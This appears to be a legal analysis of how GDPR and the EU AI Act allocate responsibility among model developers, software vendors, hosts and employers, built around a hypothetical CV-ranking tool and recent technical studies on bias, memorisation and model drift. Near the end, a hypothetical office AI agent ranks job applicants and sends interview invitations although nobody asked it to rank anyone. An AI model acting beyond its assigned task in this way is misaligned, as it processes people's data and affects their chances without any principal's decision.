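CIPL also objects to the weight the ICO gives to information, arguing that how much a customer knows about a model should matter for assessing transparency, not for deciding who the controller is. It says that a company that downloads an open model may lack expertise too, and that a company that neglects basic checks should not be able to pass its duties to the developer. CIPL adds that even customers with little expertise can use tools to test how a model performs for their purposes.

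This is the best argument against the ICO's position. If a customer's ignorance made the developer a joint controller, the customer would have a reason not to ask questions. The ICO answered only that the information a customer has and the control the developer gives it both matter when assessing roles. It could have distinguished between information the customer failed to request and information the developer refused to provide, because only the refusal is evidence of who is in charge.

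The claim about testing is also too strong for recruitment. A retailer can run invented CVs through the tool to see whether career gaps lower the score. If they do, the retailer still can't tell whether the developer's training text or the software firm's examples are the cause, and it may not be able to correct either.

Some defenders of suppliers go further and argue that a mere supplier has no influence on a deployer's processing. This is often correct as a description of legal roles, and both the ICO and CIPL accept that a developer may have no role at all, but it is doubtful as a description of what happens in practice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites psychological research in which people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output has several causes, including design features that the provider controls and conditions at the deployer's workplace.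 For example, a tool that shows recruiters a bold green tick next to ten names has probably influenced whom they interview, even if its maker never handles a CV.

Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act requires only the provider of a high-risk system to help the people who oversee it stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, although the over-reliance happens among the deployer's staff. The maker of the green tick would probably have no role under the GDPR, because influencing a decision is less than determining why and how to process the data.

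### Sweden's guidance on fine-tuning

Over three months in spring 2026, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, advised a single company, Eggsplain, a Swedish firm that supplies servers and an app store for AI applications and adapts some of the underlying models. Eggsplain does not train models from scratch, so its position is closer to the software firm's than to the developer's. IMY's report on the project, *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), covers four situations.

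If the supplier only passes on another company's application and never handles the customer's data, it normally has no role under the GDPR in the customer's use of that application. It is still the controller of the contact details it keeps for accounts and invoices. If it fine-tunes a model on its own initiative to sell to many customers, it is normally the controller of that fine-tuning, because it decides to do it, selects the data and offers the result as its own product.

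If the supplier fine-tunes a model for one customer, IMY normally regards the customer as the controller and the supplier as a processor. The customer states the purpose, selects or provides the training data, says what the model should optimise for, and sets the limits for training and testing. The supplier can still choose its tools, working method and some technical settings.

In the fourth situation, the two companies develop an application together. They are joint controllers if they also decide together on the purpose and the essential means, but a shared commercial interest is not enough. The roles can change over time. For example, a supplier may fine-tune a model for one customer as a processor, and the two may later decide together to develop it further. IMY would assess the later work separately.

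Data labelling, which IMY describes as part of the technology, could affect the parties' roles. Before fine-tuning, someone often has to label the data with the answer the model should learn to give. In recruitment, this could mean marking each past applicant as a good or bad hire. The processor role fits the supplier well if the retailer provides the labels. But if the supplier alone decides that anyone who left within a year was a bad hire, it has gone somewhat beyond choosing a working method, and people who left to care for a child may get lower scores as a result.

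The Swiss website datenrecht.ch finds the report unsurprising and doubts whether companies can separate the four situations so precisely in practice. That doubt is reasonable, because a supplier that fine-tunes for one customer will usually learn something it can use for the next. In *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), the Swedish law firm Fylgia warns that a standard agreement that makes the supplier a processor for everything may not be enough, and advises customers to map how data actually flow before they negotiate.

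IMY also separates GDPR roles from contractual liability. If an application does not work as the supplier promised, the customer may have a claim for breach of contract whether the supplier is a controller, a processor or neither. A supplier that promised a tool without bias against women could therefore owe the retailer damages even if it has no role under the GDPR, but the rejected applicant can't normally rely on that promise.

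### France and the EDPB

The French authority, CNIL, concentrates on who assembles the training data. A company that trains a chatbot on public internet data is a controller, because it decides to offer a chatbot and selects the data. A video streaming platform that reuses customer records to train a recommendation system is the controller of this new use. A supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own initiative, with a dataset it put together, is also a controller if it has its own purpose. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's summary of the French position, a company that develops an AI system on a client's behalf is a processor, and several controllers that create a dataset for a purpose they define together are joint controllers.

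These results match Sweden's, but CNIL lists "the hardware and software used" and their security among the essential means, which only a controller may decide. IMY follows the EDPB's general guidelines and lists the choice of hardware or software as non-essential. This difference could matter a lot for AI because a language model is software. Read literally, CNIL's list would make the choice of model a controller's decision, so a software firm that picked the model for its CV tool without the retailer's approval would no longer look like a processor.

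CNIL probably did not mean to go that far. Under the same wording, a processor that chose its own servers or encryption would also become a controller. CNIL's examples also depend on the purpose and the selection of data, not on software. It would still be better if the two authorities used the same list, since both apply the same regulation.

The EDPB has said less about roles in AI than its general guidelines might suggest. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked it four questions, mainly about whether models contain personal data and when companies may lawfully train and use them. In the resulting *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB says companies should settle their roles before they start processing. It notes that developing and using a model may involve successive or joint controllers, depending on the facts of each case.

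The opinion adds a duty that comes with the controller's role. If a company uses, as a controller, a model that another developer trained unlawfully and that still contains personal data, the EDPB expects authorities to consider whether the company appropriately checked how the model was trained. The check should cover, for example, where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and it should be more thorough where the risks to people in the training data are greater. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of its later use.

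The EDPB's view of information is closer to CIPL's than to the ICO's. The EDPB considers that a customer that knows too little about a model may have failed in its own duty to check, while the ICO considers that the same lack of knowledge can suggest that the developer is a joint controller. These views are compatible if both companies are controllers, but a customer that relied only on the ICO's view could be in breach.

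The check protects people whose data are in the training set. It doesn't require the retailer to ask whether the model treats applicants fairly, although other rules may. The retailer also has a financial reason to check. An authority can order a developer to erase a model where this is proportionate, and a CV tool built on it might then stop working.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover an earlier stage, the automated collection of text and images from websites. If a developer hires a scraping company and gives it documented instructions about sources and categories of data, the developer is generally the controller and the scraper may be a processor. If the developer reuses a dataset the scraper had already collected, each is in principle responsible for its own processing. If the two plan a model together and agree on what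 to collect, they are joint controllers of both the scraping and the development, even though each does only one of them. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

### One fine-tuning contract under different guidance

The authorities largely agree about collection and training, but they differ once a developer works on or runs a model for a customer. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model on 20,000 past job applications from a retailer. The retailer selects the records and asks for a model that favours people who resemble its best shop managers. The developer chooses the base model and the training settings, runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers, and refuses to explain how the base model treats career gaps.

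| Guidance | Developer's probable role | What points that way |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Joint controller | The retailer lacks meaningful influence over decisions that the developer built into the model |
| IMY | Processor | The retailer set the purpose, the data and the target, and the developer's technical choices served them |
| CNIL | Unclear | The developer works for a client, but chose software that the French text lists as an essential means |
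| EDPB | Depends on the facts | The opinion gives no default, but the retailer should check that the training was lawful |

The difference could decide whether a rejected applicant can get compensation from the developer, since a processor that supplies a biased base model may not have breached any of its duties or instructions. The applicant would be better off under the ICO's reading, which also puts a duty on the company most able to correct the model.

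The Swedish reading fits the law's wording better, though, because it starts with whose purpose the processing serves. It is also easier to apply in advance, because a retailer knows whether it chose the data and the target but can only guess whether an authority would call its influence meaningful. An EU court that followed the Court of Justice's emphasis on a controller's own purposes would probably reach the Swedish result, unless the developer also used the applications for itself.

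The authorities may differ partly because they had different companies in mind. IMY was advising a small supplier that adapts other companies' models, often on the customer's own servers. The ICO was thinking of developers that train large models and keep them closed. In an earlier project, IMY also leaned towards treating a Swedish municipality as the controller and its AI supplier, Atea, as a processor. IMY might be stricter with a large developer that withholds information, but it has not yet published an analysis of one.

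### What regulators did in 2026

On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced the results of its work with the largest model developers. Ten of them had changed or promised to change their data protection practices, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. The ICO also published its expectations for companies that develop generative models. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists the five topics they cover as transparency, the lawful ground for processing, people's rights over their data, whether models contain personal data, and sensitive data.

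The allocation of roles is not among the five topics, which mostly concern the development of models, where developers already accept that they are controllers. The ICO could therefore get commitments from ten companies without settling the dispute about roles when a customer uses the model. Starting with development is sensible, since the commitments may protect millions of people whose data are in training sets. But it leaves the ICO's 2024 position as its most detailed analysis of the relation between developers and their customers.

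The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on the same day, and Linkomies reports in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* that it also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code would be a good place for the practical examples that respondents asked for. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Caught in the web* that the Dutch authority published guidance on generative AI in July 2026 and that the French authority published guidance on agents.

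The larger project in the EU is a set of joint guidelines by the EDPB and the European Commission on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released in May, the Board promised to publish them during 2026 and called them crucial as a "single, harmonised reference point". Their usefulness to companies in an AI supply chain will depend on how fully they explain what follows when a company is a provider under the AI Act but is a processor, or has no role at all, under data protection law.

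The provider of a high-risk AI system must sign a declaration of conformity, which includes a statement that the system complies with EU data protection law. The provider may not be a controller for anything the system does, but a retailer that is the controller may want to rely on the statement. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB lets authorities take the declaration into account but does not accept it as conclusive proof. The retailer can therefore keep the declaration on file, but it must still check for itself how the developer trained the model.

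## What technical studies show about who controls a deployed model

The ICO argues that a developer's early choices predetermine the means of later processing. This is partly a claim about engineering, so experiments can test it. If biases from training survive whatever customers do to a model, those customers control less than their legal role suggests. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that developers and downstream companies each control part of a model's behaviour. Some also point to the company that runs the servers, which the debate about roles tends to overlook.

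### Biases that survive new instructions

Writing instructions for a model is the easiest way to adapt it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether this changes gender stereotypes in four open-weight models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The researchers used 3,160 sentences that each contained two occupations and a pronoun. The pronoun could refer to either occupation in half of the sentences and to only one in the other half. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They compared each model's raw word predictions with its answers after written instructions, with and without worked examples.

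Instructions hardly changed the pattern of the models' biases. For every model, the correlation between the biases before and after was at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently. But correlation measures the pattern of the biases, not their size. Instructions cut the average bias of the larger Llama model from 22% to 10%, while Falcon's fell only from 29% to 28%. A software firm that can only write instructions therefore has some influence over bias in its CV tool, but how much depends on the model it bought.

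It is less clear how much fine-tuning helps. Sivakumar and colleagues note that earlier studies, mostly of an older type of model, largely found that bias in the original model did not predict bias after fine-tuning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), however, reports that a correction trained on base versions of Llama and Mistral also greatly reduced bias in the chat versions, and concludes that ordinary fine-tuning can't change such biases. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that a developer can correct the base model once and improve many products built on it.

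Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, reports that many organisations screen CVs with general-purpose models they haven't adapted. Many of the models she tested could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. They also selected demographic groups at different rates, sometimes in favour of historically marginalised candidates, so a retailer can't predict the direction of a bias without testing.

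*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses hiring data from the vendor pymetrics. Forty-two of the vendor's models screened applicants for more than one company. If one of these models rejected an applicant at one company, it automatically rejected them at any other company that used it. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so only the vendor can notice when one model rejects the same person for several jobs.

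### Training data that come back out

Models can also reproduce personal data from their training text. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses and gave the Pythia models the words that came before each one in the original document. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%.

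Such averages reveal little about any one person's data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the book's opening words were enough to extract a nearly perfect copy. A developer therefore can't show that its model is anonymous by pointing to a low average.

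These tests prompt the model with training text, which ordinary users rarely type. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared this method with more ordinary prompts on three models whose training data are public. The longest stretch copied from the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens with everyday sentences, against 25 to 32 when the prompt was the start of a training document. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did when given the start of a training document, but the copied text was mostly duplicated licences, code and templates.

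DFM Decoder, one of the three models, was made by training another, Comma, on a further 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish collection. This only modestly reduced long verbatim copying of Comma's original training data, so a downstream company can't rely on further training to remove what the developer's model memorised.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) shows that models also memorise personal data from the files used to fine-tune them. The researchers tested four countermeasures, all of which involved trade-offs between privacy, usefulness and stability. If a CV tool reveals a former applicant's phone number, the number could have come from the developer's web data or the software firm's own examples, and someone would have to search both to find out. Barmina and colleagues could do this kind of search only because they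 chose models with public training data, which ruled out most open-weight models.

### When the model changes under its customers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early study of changes in hosted language models. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions about whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 improved a lot on the same task, so the decline was not general. Because the study compared two dated versions, a customer who had recorded the version could have explained the difference. Later papers sometimes wrongly cite the result as a change that happened without a new version.

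Changes in a supposedly fixed version are harder to explain. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. She sent 5,400 requests to one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and sent the same prompts again a year later. Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more than others in the first test and €13,000 more in the second. An advantage for founders with French names in the first test had disappeared by the second.

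If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large across all nine measured effects about once in 200 tries. No single effect passed the strictest statistical test, so the result is good evidence that the overall pattern changed but weaker evidence about any one group. Facchini also did not record in 2025 which model the service reported using. A third test, five weeks after the second, detected no change.

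Models differed more clearly from their successors. DeepSeek's earlier model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in the amount shrank. An auditor who relied on the old results would have looked for bias in the amounts rather than in the choice of whom to fund.

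The company that runs a model can change it too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months and tracked the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which many companies host without having trained them. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and two of the hosts they asked declined to give details about earlier suspected changes.

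A host could change applicants' scores through its choice of hardware or software and still be a processor, since the EDPB usually treats that choice as a non-essential means.

A bug can change what customers receive without anyone deciding to change it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of a 2025 fault that misdirected up to 16% of requests to one of its models. "Determining" the means suggests a choice, so the term fits such faults badly.

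Customers lose even more control when a provider retires a model. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), retirements force companies to move their products to another model roughly every twelve months. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. In their documentation, OpenAI and Mistral each promise six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but they gave three months' notice for the versions she had tested.

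Many downstream companies make little use of their remaining control. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines 3,933 switches away from retired models in open-source projects. Only 11% of the switches added an evaluation or a similar check to the code, and 8% changed the instructions. Recruitment vendors may be more careful than open-source projects, but a vendor that only swaps the model's name has not checked whether its rankings are still fair.

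*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers six LLM updates and six sets of test questions. An update could raise average accuracy and still make some answers worse, and no single signal predicted which ones. Even a careful software firm could therefore adopt a model that is better on average, in good faith, and still harm a few applicants whom the old one treated correctly.

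### What the downstream company changes

The software firm has the most direct control over its standing instructions to the model, or system prompt. If it tells the model to prefer candidates without career breaks, it has caused the result and can quickly undo it. But the firm may not be the only one instructing the model. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in a chain can add instructions that the others don't see. The developer's hidden instructions and the firm's own could each be harmless alone but produce a biased ranking together.

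The firm may also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages before it answers. If the retailer supplies an old hiring guide that praises "uninterrupted careers", the model may apply it, although neither the developer nor the firm chose those words. The retailer can fix this by replacing the guide. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists retrieval among the parts that a developer can also change without giving the model a new name, so control depends on who operates the search.

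Fine-tuning gives a company more power over the model and makes the effects harder to foresee. Several studies find that ordinary, harmless examples can weaken behaviour that the developer had trained into the model:

- *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of fine-tuned models from three families in nine languages. Examples with similar meaning had different effects on safety depending on the language.
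- *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a common set of helpful answers reduced safety by as much as 25%.
- *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model disclose private details that it previously withheld.

In the multilingual study, safety changed largely independently of general ability. A software firm that checks only whether its fine-tuned tool still ranks CVs accurately could therefore miss that the tool now reveals one applicant's illness to another. The firm would have caused this change without choosing it. Such fine-tuning can also use far less compute than the AI Act's threshold.

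### How faults and responsibility move along the chain

A fault that begins in one company's product often appears in another's. Chishti and colleagues gave seven Claude models 25 programming tasks, several times each. Some newer models returned differently structured data or an empty result. The test was small and manual, but it shows how a fault can spread. If a CV tool expects a score in a certain place and the new model puts it elsewhere, the tool might record a zero, even if the model assessed the applicant correctly and the software firm's code had worked for a year.

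*AI Supply Chains* (2025) represents these chains as networks in which each component passes its output to the next. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that downstream results can return to earlier stages. If a developer trains its next model on a retailer's rankings, the model could therefore learn the retailer's bias and pass it on to other customers.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh wrote in 2023 that when several companies jointly produce a result, each can see only part of the chain. They called the limit of that view the "accountability horizon". Widder and Nafus published interviews with 27 AI engineers the same year, and found that the engineers often regarded preventing harm as a task for someone earlier or later in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) links this attitude to modular design, because companies take responsibility only for the components they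 directly control.

The interviews show how engineers think about responsibility, which may differ from what they could do. An engineer who builds a general model can't know every use of it, but she can often test for common ones. Recruitment is common enough for a developer to expect it.

### Influence, knowledge and the power to stop

A company can cause a harm without knowing about it, or know about it without being able to stop it. The table applies the studies to four faults in a CV tool.

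| Fault | Who causes it | Who can detect it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model marks down career gaps | Developer | Anyone who tests with invented CVs, though only the developer can look for the cause in the training data | Developer, by correcting the model; retailer, by reviewing rejections or dropping the tool |
| New server settings shift the scores | Host | Host; customers who test regularly can see that something changed | Host |
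| Fine-tuning makes the tool reveal private details | Software firm | Software firm, if it tests for this | Software firm, by returning to the earlier version |
| One model rejects the same person at several employers | Vendor and employers together | Vendor | Vendor; each employer only for its own jobs |

Under the GDPR's test, influence counts only if it is over the purposes or essential means of processing, which don't clearly include how a model judges applicants. Knowledge is not part of the definition of a controller.

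The power to stop a system counts indirectly towards being a controller. The Lithuanian health agency could be a controller partly because it had not objected to the app's release. But a developer does not become a controller just because it is the only company able to repair a model.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the company that uses the system primarily responsible. This approach fits the technical evidence better than a single test does, but its outcomes would be harder to predict, because in the first row of the table the developer contributes most while the retailer can protect applicants most quickly.

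### What an outsider could verify

Any test based on facts needs evidence that still exists when a dispute arises. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and services of nine developers. All nine offered dated or numbered model versions, but only two published a list showing which version each general model name currently referred to. Seven published safety figures. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety report.

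One researcher did the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable. However, the gap seems technically avoidable. The hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are still using the same model.

| Fact | Evidence | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the tool requested, and when | Software firm's logs | Yes, if the firm kept them |
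| Which instructions, documents and cut-off applied that day | Dated copies held by the firm and the retailer | Yes, except for instructions the developer hides |
| Which examples the firm used for fine-tuning | Training files and contracts | Yes, with access to them |
| Which model actually answered | Name returned with the answer | Usually only on the developer's or host's word |
| Whether behaviour changed | The same tests on recorded dates | Yes, but usually not why |
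| Whether training data caused a bias | The developer's data and further experiments | Rarely |

A retailer or software firm can produce the fifth kind of evidence itself by running the same invented CVs through the tool every month. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a fixed model version behaved differently in June and August, and it recommends recording dates and test results as well as the model's name. Each CV needs several runs because models vary even without an update. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the same version contradicted itself in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

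Independent researchers could run such tests too, but six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have non-compete terms that might cover it. Even perfect monthly tests would not reveal whether the developer changed the model or the host changed its servers. To find that out, an authority would have to order both companies to hand over their internal release records.

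## One recruiting tool under three ways of allocating responsibility

Suppose it is 2028 and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to recruitment. Developer A trained a general-purpose model and runs it on its own servers. Software firm B, which has fifteen employees, built a CV-ranking tool on the model and sells it under its own name. B first sold the tool in January 2028, too late for the exemption for older systems. Retailer C uses the tool to shortlist applicants for shop jobs. When something goes wrong, the companies' contracts, the GDPR's factual test and the AI Act often assign responsibility differently.

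### The assumed contracts

Both contracts are standard terms written by the vendor. When the ICO opened its 2024 consultation, Kathryn Wynn, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, said developers might sell access on non-negotiable terms that assume the customer is the controller and the developer is the processor.

| Subject | A's contract with B | B's contract with C |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | B's customers are controllers, B is their processor and A is a subprocessor | C is the controller and B the processor |
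| Use of CVs | A may use customers' content to improve its services | B may use CVs only to rank C's applicants |
| Changes | A may replace the model at any time if its main functions remain | B may update the tool |
| Purpose | Any lawful business use | Ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs |
| Results | B judges whether they suit its product | C makes all hiring decisions and answers for what agents do on its behalf |
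| Cap on the vendor's liability | €100,000 | €100,000 |

B's commitments conflict because it lets A use the CVs to improve A's services but has promised C to use them only for ranking. A small firm can easily end up in this position if it accepts A's terms online and copies its own from a template.

EU law doesn't allow contracts alone to settle responsibility. If it did, the labels in these terms would apply without any factual test and bind everyone, including applicants who never saw them.

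### Five events

1. A's model gives applicants over fifty lower scores than younger applicants with equal experience.
2. A replaces the model overnight with a newer version. The rankings become more accurate on average, but part-time workers fall down the list.
3. C lowers its shortlist cut-off from 70 points to 60 and starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion.
4. A trains its next model on the CVs of C's applicants.
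5. C's managers also use a general office assistant, an AI agent that B built on A's model for routine work. One manager tells it to fill eight interview slots on Saturday. It reads 60 applications, ranks them and invites the top eight, although nobody asked for a ranking.

| Event | Responsible under the contracts | Responsible under the GDPR | Responsible under the AI Act | Who could have prevented the harm |
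|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against older applicants | C towards applicants | C as controller; A and B only if they broke a processor's duties, unless A is a joint controller | B as the tool's provider; C for human oversight | A by correcting the model; B by testing it; C by reviewing rejections |
| New model version | C towards applicants; B had to judge the new results | C as controller, with the same doubt about A | Probably B as provider | A by keeping the old version available; B by testing the new one |
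| Lower cut-off and promotions | C | C | C for promotions; B or C for the cut-off, depending on B's first assessment | C |
| CVs as training data | C towards applicants; B towards C for breaking its promise | A for the training; B and C perhaps for handing over the CVs | Nobody takes on a new role | A by not using them; B by refusing A's terms |
| Ranking by an agent | C | Probably C | Unsettled | C by restricting the agent's access; B by restricting its default powers |

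### Faults inside the model

If the contracts alone determined who was responsible, C would answer to the older applicants and could recover at most €100,000 from B. A would owe nothing, because B agreed to judge whether the results suited its product.

The GDPR leads to a similar result. C is the controller of the ranking, and A and B are probably processors that have broken no duty, though the ICO might call A a joint controller. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on C, which knows least about the model, although C can still protect applicants by having someone read the rejected CVs.

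The AI Act works better here because B, as the provider of a high-risk tool, must check it for bias before selling it, and B knows the tool is for recruitment, while A may not. B could submit 500 pairs of invented CVs, identical within each pair except for the year of graduation, and count how often the older candidate scores lower. If B finds a bias, it can choose another model or delay the sale, but the Act doesn't entitle B to a corrected model from A.

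Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, suggests a comparable division of work for a small company that fine-tunes an open model. The company would document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, and the original developer would do the heavy work of improving the model. That division seems right for B too, but it leaves older applicants exposed if B tests badly and A has no reason to check.

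The new model version is a harder case under the AI Act. Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the model inside a recruiting tool with a newer one, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. He thinks the result depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. But in his example the vendor decides to change the model, while here A decides and B finds out the next morning.

Under Article 25, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A literal reading could make A the provider of a tool it has never seen. More plausibly, B remains the provider, because it built a product whose central part another company can replace overnight.

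Under either reading, B might not hear about the change in time. Schnurr finds that the Act largely fails to address how companies should notify each other of modifications, and sees no direct duty on a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified a system. A contract could solve the problem more simply than either law. A clause requiring A to keep the old version running for 90 days would give B time to repeat its tests, but a firm with fifteen employees is unlikely to persuade A to add it to its standard terms.

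### A change that the retailer makes

All three methods point to C as responsible for the promotions. C used the tool outside the purpose in B's contract, and it decided why to process its employees' data. Under the AI Act, recruitment and promotion are separate high-risk uses. Schnurr reads the Act's structure as suggesting that moving from one listed use to another is a substantial modification, which would make C the provider of the tool for promotions. He finds it less clear what happens when a company widens a single listed use, for instance by ranking applicants for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.

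Lowering the cut-off looks harmless because more people reach the shortlist. Suppose that at 70 points, 30 of every 100 older applicants and 40 of every 100 younger ones get through. At 60 points, the numbers are 35 and 60. An older applicant's chance, as a share of a younger one's, changes as follows:

30 ÷ 40 = 75% before

35 ÷ 60 ≈ 58% after

C has widened the gap without changing any code. It is responsible under the GDPR either way, but its role under the AI Act depends partly on what B's first assessment foresaw. A factual test adds little to the contract in a case like this, because the company named in the contract also made the decision.

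### Applicants' CVs as training data

The GDPR's test works best when A trains on the CVs. A's contract calls it a subprocessor but lets it use the data, so under the contracts alone the applicants would have no claim on A. Under the GDPR, A is the controller of the training and can owe them compensation.

The result would be much the same if A had hidden the purpose. Suppose A promised in its terms never to train on customers' content but did so anyway. B would have a claim for breach of contract, if it found out, while A would be a controller under the GDPR whatever it had promised.

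The AI Act adds little. Teichmann explains that developers of general-purpose models must publish summaries of their training data. An applicant might learn from such a summary that A trains on customers' content, but that gives her no claim against A.

The GDPR's advantage depends on someone discovering the training. C can't see into A's systems, and A has no reason to disclose it. The clause that reserves the right to use customers' content may be the best clue that C or an authority will get.

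### Who pays €2 million

Suppose A's new model reveals health details and phone numbers from 1,000 of the CVs to strangers, and a court puts each applicant's damage at €2,000:

1,000 × €2,000 = €2 million

The court treats the transfer of the CVs and the training as one set of operations. It holds A 70% responsible, B 20% for sending the CVs to A against C's instructions, and C 10% for approving A as a subprocessor without asking what A did with data. The shares are therefore €1.4 million, €400,000 and €200,000.

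Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the applicants can claim the full €2 million from any of the three companies, regardless of the caps. They will probably sue C because it is the only one they know.

Contractual caps may then limit how much the companies can recover from each other. A's cap limits what B can claim from A, and B's cap limits what C can claim from B. A and C have no contract with each other, so no cap limits claims between them. The GDPR doesn't settle whether courts should apply the caps to these claims. The table shows who finally bears the loss if they do.

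| Situation | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants sue C | €1.4 million | €100,000 | €500,000 |
| Applicants sue B | €100,000 | €1.7 million | €200,000 |
| Applicants sue A | €1.4 million | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Courts ignore the caps, whoever the applicants sue | €1.4 million | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Labels settle the roles and applicants sue C | Nothing | €100,000 | €1.9 million |

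The applicants receive €2 million in every row, as long as the company they sue can pay. In the second row, B would probably go bankrupt, and the applicants might then have to sue another company for the rest. B would lose more than four times its own share because it can recover only €100,000 of A's €1.4 million.

In the last row, the label moves A's entire loss to C. This shows how much a customer gains from the functional test, even after accepting a bad contract.

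The logs that the AI Act requires can at least serve as evidence. Teichmann notes that a company using a high-risk system must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But an applicant who first hears of the problem after eight months may find that C has already deleted them.

If the damage came instead from the model's bias against older applicants, C might be unable to recover anything from A. The factual test gives C little protection against a vendor that supplies a faulty model, although it protects C well against one that exploits data.

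### If B runs an open-weight model itself

Suppose B downloads an open-weight model from A and runs it on rented servers. A can't replace B's copy or collect the CVs, so two of the five events can no longer happen in the same way. The bias against older applicants remains, but A has no GDPR role in the ranking.

Teichmann argues that developers that release their weights should have lighter duties, and that the burden should shift to whoever deploys the model once the developer gives up control over how others use it. This is convincing for anything B does after the download, but less so for the bias, because A had full control when it trained the model, before it published the weights.

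The AI Act is also awkward to apply here. Its open-source exemption from written agreements with suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, so A would need an agreement with B, a company it may never have heard of. If 5,000 firms had downloaded the model, A could hardly negotiate with each of them. Publishing a standard document with the weights might work instead.

If B runs the model itself, it has to secure the servers, but it can also fine-tune the model, decide when to update it and keep an exact copy. If an applicant complains, B can run her CV through the same version again under the same settings.

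### An agent that nobody told to rank

Only the contract makes clear who is responsible for the office assistant, because in it C agreed to answer for whatever agents do on its behalf. However, B wrote that clause and also designed the agent.

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decided why and how to process the applications. The manager wanted eight interviews and did not think about how the agent would choose the candidates. Nobody at A or B knew about the interviews. No person chose the ranking, but it would be absurd if that left the applicants with no controller to turn to.

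The ICO rejects that conclusion in its January 2026 report on AI agents. It considers organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also admits that roles in an agent's supply chain can be hard to determine, and warns against purposes so broad that they cover almost any task. According to BABL AI's *ICO Warns Agentic AI Could Raise Major Data Protection Risks*, the ICO says that neither developers nor deployers fully control how such systems behave. The report has limited legal weight because it concerns UK law and, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes, the ICO did not intend it as guidance.

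C is still the most likely controller, because the ranking served C's hiring and C connected the agent to a folder of applications. B's position is less certain. If B's default settings opened every folder and C couldn't change them, B decided which data the agent would process, which is an essential means of processing. But B would also need a purpose of its own to be a controller.

The AI Act is hard to apply here because B sold the assistant for routine office work and C never decided to use it for recruitment. If the ranking counts as a change of purpose, C has unintentionally become the provider of a high-risk system. If it doesn't, the assistant has ranked people for jobs even though no company had to assess it for that use.

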